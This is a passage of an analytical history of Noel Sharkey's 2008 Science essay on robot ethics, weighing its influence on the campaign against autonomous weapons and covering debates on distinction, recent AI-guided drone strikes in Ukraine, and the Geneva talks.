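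Arkin's comparison with soldiers is harder to dismiss. Sharkey replied that if troops behave badly, armies should train and supervise them better. That is sensible, but a robot might still do better than actual troops. His own test in the 2012 paper was whether machines could tell combatants from civilians "as well as human soldiers can". By that test, a robot needs to shoot fewer people wrongly than soldiers do in the same situations, even if it doesn't understand the frightened mother as a person would. In principle, someone could measure that. Sharkey also objected that nobody can hold a robot responsible when it kills the wrong person, and no such measurement would settle that objection.

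### Places without civilians

Another objection is that some battles take place where there are hardly any civilians, such as far out at sea. Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that the principle of distinction regulates how people use weapons, not the weapons themselves, so it can limit where and when a commander may deploy an autonomous weapon but cannot support a blanket ban on present or near-future ones.

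Wood's argument is a good reply to Sharkey's 2012 case for a total ban, at least to the part that rests on distinction. It does little to weaken the *Science* essay, where Sharkey wrote about encounters at close quarters and called for guidelines. A guideline that kept autonomous weapons out of towns would fit both Wood's argument and the essay.

Distinction can still be hard in an empty sea or desert. The law also protects combatants who are wounded or have surrendered. Human Rights Watch gives the example of a robot sentry that has shot an intruder once and would have to decide whether he is badly hurt, pretending, or merely knocked over. Sharkey points out that warships carry noncombatants such as chaplains and medical staff. A weapon that recognises only equipment can still find that equipment near civilians. The Israeli Harpy drone circles until it detects a radar that isn't on its list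 of friendly ones, then dives into it. Sharkey objected that the drone could not tell whether the radar was at an anti-aircraft site or on the roof of a school.

### Fifty years

In 2009 Sharkey told a gathering in London that a robot able to tell friend from foe was at least 50 years away, according to Hartley's TechRadar report, *Robotics Prof issues warning on military bots*. His 2012 forecast was more careful. He thought machines might manage some limited visual discrimination in narrow circumstances within 50 years, but suspected that they might never match people.

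If "friend from foe" means recognising a type of vehicle or following a particular person, the 2009 forecast was far too pessimistic. Both Russia and Ukraine now use drones that lock on to a target after an operator has chosen it, and they do so at scale, according to Meduza's (2026) summary of an *NYT* report. In 2012 Sharkey thought a robot's sensors could detect that something was human but not much else. Machine learning was an unexpected breakthrough, at least for recognising objects.

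Some weapons already select targets without an operator. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes Russian V2U drones that do this and lack the parts an operator would need to control them. Ukraine may have used such weapons earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a report, which surfaced in June and which the journal treats as unconfirmed, that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar without human oversight around mid-2024. AFP says autonomous weapons are not yet in widespread use.

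None of this shows that a machine can tell civilians from combatants. These reports describe drones that found and hit targets, but none gives the rate at which a drone told the two groups apart. There appears to be no public test that measures this. A useful test would include fighters without uniforms, armed civilians and people trying to surrender, and would give soldiers the same scenes for comparison. Until someone publishes such a test, both the 50-year forecast and Arkin's more hopeful one remain unresolved for the task Sharkey cared about most.

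### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Kramer (2026) reported the attack in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Ukrainian officers and drone experts said operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station and then choose its exact target, probably a propane tank, by itself. An analyst at CSIS called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

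The evidence comes mainly from Ukrainian officials and investigators. The drone flew in a group of about six. None transmitted radio signals, and they had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Officials said the drone's small Nvidia computer, which costs a few hundred dollars, was unencrypted, so they could read which kinds of objects the software had learned to attack. Meduza notes that the Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, though reporters saw two others.

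This does not prove Sharkey right, because the drone did not mistake a student for a soldier. It failed to get round a building near the station and blew up, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming at civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks in its trials. People chose those targets, and a drone that recognised propane tanks perfectly would still have attacked them. To spare anyone standing beside a tank, it would also have needed some way to notice them, and nothing in the report suggests that it had one.

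Robert Sparrow, the philosopher who criticised robot pets, doubts that the drone was fully autonomous. In the Jacobin interview *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), he points out that people chose the station and the type of target, and decided to launch. He compares the drone to the Harpy, which has long been able to do much the same with radars. The drone probably counts as an autonomous weapon under the definition used here, because it picked the particular object to hit without further human intervention. But its operators had left it very little to choose, and Sparrow had no obvious reason to play the case down, since he supports a ban on autonomous weapons.

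Sparrow also says that some drones chase a target by themselves because jamming makes it impossible to keep a human in the loop. Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, expects jamming to make long-range drones more autonomous too. In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), he predicts that it will eventually make satellite navigation impossible across Russia and Ukraine, so the drones will need another way to find their targets. Sharkey does not mention jamming in *Science*. It gives armies a stronger reason for autonomy than the one he gave, because it applies even when every drone has its own pilot. An army short of pilots could train more, but jamming would block their signals too.

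## Did the essay launch the campaign against autonomous weapons?

The essay probably did little to start the campaign, although Sharkey himself did a great deal. He had been warning about armed robots in print for sixteen months before *Science* published the essay. The people who built the campaign drew on his other articles and on work by other scholars, and he also helped them in person.

Sharkey opened his press campaign with an opinion piece in *The Guardian* in August 2007. *Targeting Lethal Weapons* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019), a study of six disarmament campaigns, reports that he also began asking states that year to negotiate a "global code of conduct" on autonomous weapons. In November he published "Automated Killers and the Computing Profession" in the magazine *Computer*, and in July 2008 "Cassandra or False Prophet of Doom" in *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. "Grounds for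 Discrimination", on robots and the principle of distinction, followed in a defence journal that October. The *Science* essay was at least his fifth piece on the subject, and its call for guidelines was close to the code of conduct he had asked for in 2007.

What *Science* offered was a much wider scientific readership, though most of the journalists who covered the essay wrote about robot nannies.

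### How four academics became a campaign

*Armed military robots* (Altmann, Asaro and colleagues, 2013) gives the founders' account of how ICRAC began. Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann, and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow met in Sheffield in September 2009, one of them electronically, after reading each other's papers. All four were worried that US forces were planning autonomous weapons while no governments were discussing them, and they founded ICRAC.

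They do not say which papers they had read. The *Science* essay, then nine months old, may have been one of them, but the others had published their own work. In his 2007 article "Killer Robots", Sparrow argued that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, and that no one is clearly responsible for deaths caused by an autonomous weapon. In 2008, Asaro wrote about whether robots would make it easier to start a war, which became the first concern on ICRAC's list.

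In their *Mission Statement* (2009), ICRAC's founders called for urgent international discussion of arms control for military robots. They wanted the discussion to consider prohibiting autonomous weapons, keeping nuclear weapons off unmanned systems, banning robot weapons in space, and limiting the range and weapons of remote-controlled systems.

This went well beyond the guidelines Sharkey had asked for in *Science*. The objection had changed too. In the essay, his objection was that machines could not tell combatants from civilians, a problem that better machines might overcome. The founders wrote that "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people", which would rule out even a machine that never made a mistake.

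ICRAC was still asking only for a discussion. It went further at a workshop in Berlin in the autumn of 2010 (September by the founders' account, October according to ICRAC's website), where a majority of those present voted for a statement calling for an outright ban on the further development and use of autonomous weapons. Among the 21 people who signed it was Colin Allen, who had commented on the essay when the *Moral Machines* blog posted it. This connects a reader of the essay with the campaign, but only weakly, since Allen had co-written a book on robot ethics.

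Professional campaigners became involved through Richard Moyes, who had worked on the international bans on landmines and cluster munitions. He approached the founders early on and took their concerns to other organisations. In February 2012 Human Rights Watch asked ICRAC how autonomous weapons related to the law of war, and the two groups began working together. According to the founders, they met four other groups in New York that October, including Moyes's organisation, Article 36. The six groups agreed to form a coalition and campaign for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons.

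On 19 November 2012 Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a report written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. The US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomous weapons the same week, and the founders say that governments began discussing the issue in earnest then. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London on 23 April 2013. ICRAC was one of nine organisations on its steering committee, according to Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*.

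Accounts differ on how central Sharkey's group, ICRAC, was at this stage. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen date the New York meeting to 17 November and do not list ICRAC among the seven groups there. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch told them that the organisers first talked to groups they knew from the cluster munitions campaign, and only later invited Sharkey to join. The founders' account may be more reliable because they wrote it within a year of the events, though they also had a stake in how their role was described. Either way, Sharkey was already helping Human Rights Watch, which interviewed him for *Losing Humanity* in September 2012 and had him review the report's technical content.

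### Who cited the essay?

The campaign's founders don't mention the essay, though one would expect somebody involved to do so if it had started the campaign. Nor, in effect, does Sharkey's own university, which had a strong motive to mention it. The University of Sheffield submitted *Shaping international policy and stimulating international public debate on Autonomous Weapons Systems* to the 2014 round of Britain's national research assessment, which rewards universities for research that has had effects outside academia. Sheffield credits the *Guardian* piece with launching Sharkey's press campaign, and "Cassandra" with establishing him as the foremost expert urging caution. It mentions *Science* once, in a list of journals that had published him, and leaves the essay out of its six references.

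Sheffield was trying to prove its influence, so it would hardly have left out an article in one of the world's best-known journals if it could trace a campaign back to it. The omission doesn't seem to be explained by the essay being a commentary when the references were supposed to be research. Those references include "Cassandra", which is only four pages long, and Sheffield also credits the *Guardian* piece, which is not research.

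One detail in the submission does favour the essay. Sheffield says that journalists were especially keen to talk to Sharkey throughout 2009, and attributes this to "Cassandra", published in July 2008. The *Science* essay, published that December, fits the timing rather better. However, journalists also had other reasons to contact a robotics professor in 2009. P. W. Singer's book on robots in war, *Wired for War*, came out that year, and the US military by then had more than 6,000 unmanned aircraft, up from fewer than 50 in 2000.

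Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote the first UN report to discuss the subject at any length, *Interim report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2010). Its section on robots cites "Automated Killers" and a 2009 article by Sharkey on proportionality, along with work by Arkin, Asaro and Sparrow, but not the essay. Alston's main request, that the Secretary-General convene officials, lawyers, philosophers and engineers to advise on "measures and guidelines", resembles the essay's. Sharkey had been asking for something similar since 2007, though, so Alston need not have got the idea from the *Science* essay.

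None of the 183 notes in Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* cites the essay either. About twenty of them name Sharkey, citing "Automated Killers", three of his later publications, the interview and several emails. The director of Human Rights Watch's arms division wrote to Sheffield that Sharkey's work had been "hugely influential" in the report. He was writing to help the university's case, but the notes support his claim. The report also draws heavily on Sparrow, whose "Killer Robots" appears in eight of the notes on who would be accountable for unlawful deaths.

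Alston's successor, Christof Heyns, went further and asked all states to declare national moratoria on testing, producing and using autonomous weapons. The 92 notes in his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) are the strongest evidence against the essay's influence, because Heyns makes two of the essay's main points and credits both to other works. He cites "Grounds for Discrimination" for the claim that sensors are inadequate, and a paper by Asaro for the difficulty of turning the legal definition of a civilian into a computer program.

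An essay can influence people who don't cite it, since a lawyer may first hear of a problem in a short essay and then cite something more thorough. But Alston, Human Rights Watch and Heyns did all cite a short piece, "Automated Killers," which was only three pages long and a year older than the essay.

### The organisations that took it up

In the political scientist Charli Carpenter's explanation of such campaigns, no single article matters much. In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (2011), she compared two kinds of weapon that campaigners had taken up, landmines and blinding lasers, with two that they had not, depleted uranium and autonomous weapons. She argues that much depends on which issues the best-connected organisations adopt. Individual advocates can press a cause for years without success if those organisations are not interested.

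The history of autonomous weapons fits this well. When Carpenter's article appeared in February 2011, Sharkey had been writing about the danger for more than three years and ICRAC had existed for more than one, but there was no campaign. Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross had at first dismissed the subject as too close to science fiction. Less than two years later, Human Rights Watch had taken up the issue and a coalition had formed. The day *Losing Humanity* came out, Carpenter called this a watershed on the politics blog Duck of Minerva and predicted that the issue would now move to the centre of the disarmament agenda. She also noted that some scholars had been calling for a ban since at least 2004, at least eight years before there was a campaign.

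Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen think Carpenter gives the large organisations too much credit. They point out that Moyes was interested in a ban in March 2008, nine months before the essay, and that Article 36 publicly called for one in March 2012, eight months before *Losing Humanity*. At Human Rights Watch, a planning memo had circulated since October 2011 without much urgency. In their view, a small circle of professional campaigners, who move between organisations and know each other well, looks for a new cause when an old one winds down. Almost every group on the first steering committee had worked on the landmine campaign or had leaders who had. They argue that Human Rights Watch then acted quickly because Article 36 had acted first and both wanted to shape the issue.

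Rivalry may well have sped things up, but it can't be the whole reason, because by the founders' account Human Rights Watch approached ICRAC a month before Article 36's announcement. The Berlin statement had demanded a prohibition in 2010, so Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen are also too quick to say that the campaigners wanted a ban while ICRAC wanted only tighter regulation. The campaigners narrowed the demand by leaving out ICRAC's proposed limits on remote-controlled weapons, and they built their case on protecting civilians, the subject they knew best.

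Sharkey could have played a role under either explanation. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen write that the initiative came from outside the disarmament world, and they begin their account with him. The campaigners knew how to get a weapon banned but didn't know what a robot could do, and he could tell them. It is much harder to find anything that depended on the essay. If *Science* had turned it down, Sharkey's earlier articles, the other founders' papers and Moyes's interest in a ban would all still have existed.

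### The talks in Geneva

The campaign soon led governments to discuss autonomous weapons. In May 2014, 87 countries met in Geneva for four days under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries. Sharkey debated Arkin in front of the delegates. Five states (Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Pakistan and the Holy See) called for a ban. Afterwards, in *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission*, Sharkey (2014) announced that ICRAC had achieved the first part of its mission. This was fair, because the founders had asked for such a discussion.

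Turning the discussion into rules took much longer. The CCW decides by consensus, so a few determined states can delay the rest. By October 2016 its members had held three informal meetings of experts (Sauer 2016, *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*). By November 2018, 28 countries supported a ban, 26 of them associated with the Non-Aligned Movement. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen note that many of these 26 were more concerned about falling behind richer armies than about civilians. Britain had opposed a ban in 2015, arguing that existing law was enough. Norway, which had sponsored earlier disarmament campaigns, stood aside.

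Human Rights Watch eventually lost patience with the CCW and considered how a treaty could be negotiated elsewhere, either through the UN General Assembly or in a separate process (Human Rights Watch, 2021). It has also described the CCW talks as "going nowhere" and asked for negotiations in which a majority could decide.

On 21 November 2026 governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. If it isn't, it will be closer to the guidelines Sharkey asked for in 2008 than to the ban he has campaigned for since.

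### Why was there no campaign against robot nannies?

Sharkey gave care robots twice as much space in the essay as weapons, yet care robots drew no comparable campaign. He and Amanda Sharkey went on writing about robot nannies, but both joined the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, where she is now a vice-chair and he is emeritus chair.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen argue that organisations choose causes to suit the skills and contacts they already have, which may explain why autonomous weapons drew a campaign and care robots did not. Groups that had fought landmines had experienced staff, a body of law to appeal to and a UN treaty whose members met every year. No such network existed to take up the loneliness of children and old people. A lack of victims doesn't easily explain the difference. Nobody could point to a child whom a robot nanny had harmed, but campaigners couldn't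 point to victims of fully autonomous weapons in 2013 either, which is one reason Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen find that campaign puzzling.

It is also hard to say what a campaign against robot nannies would have demanded. Campaigners in Parliament Square used bumper stickers to call for a ban on killer robots, but Sharkey had no objection to a child spending a short time with a robot. He would have had to call for a limit on hours, and nobody had the evidence to set one.
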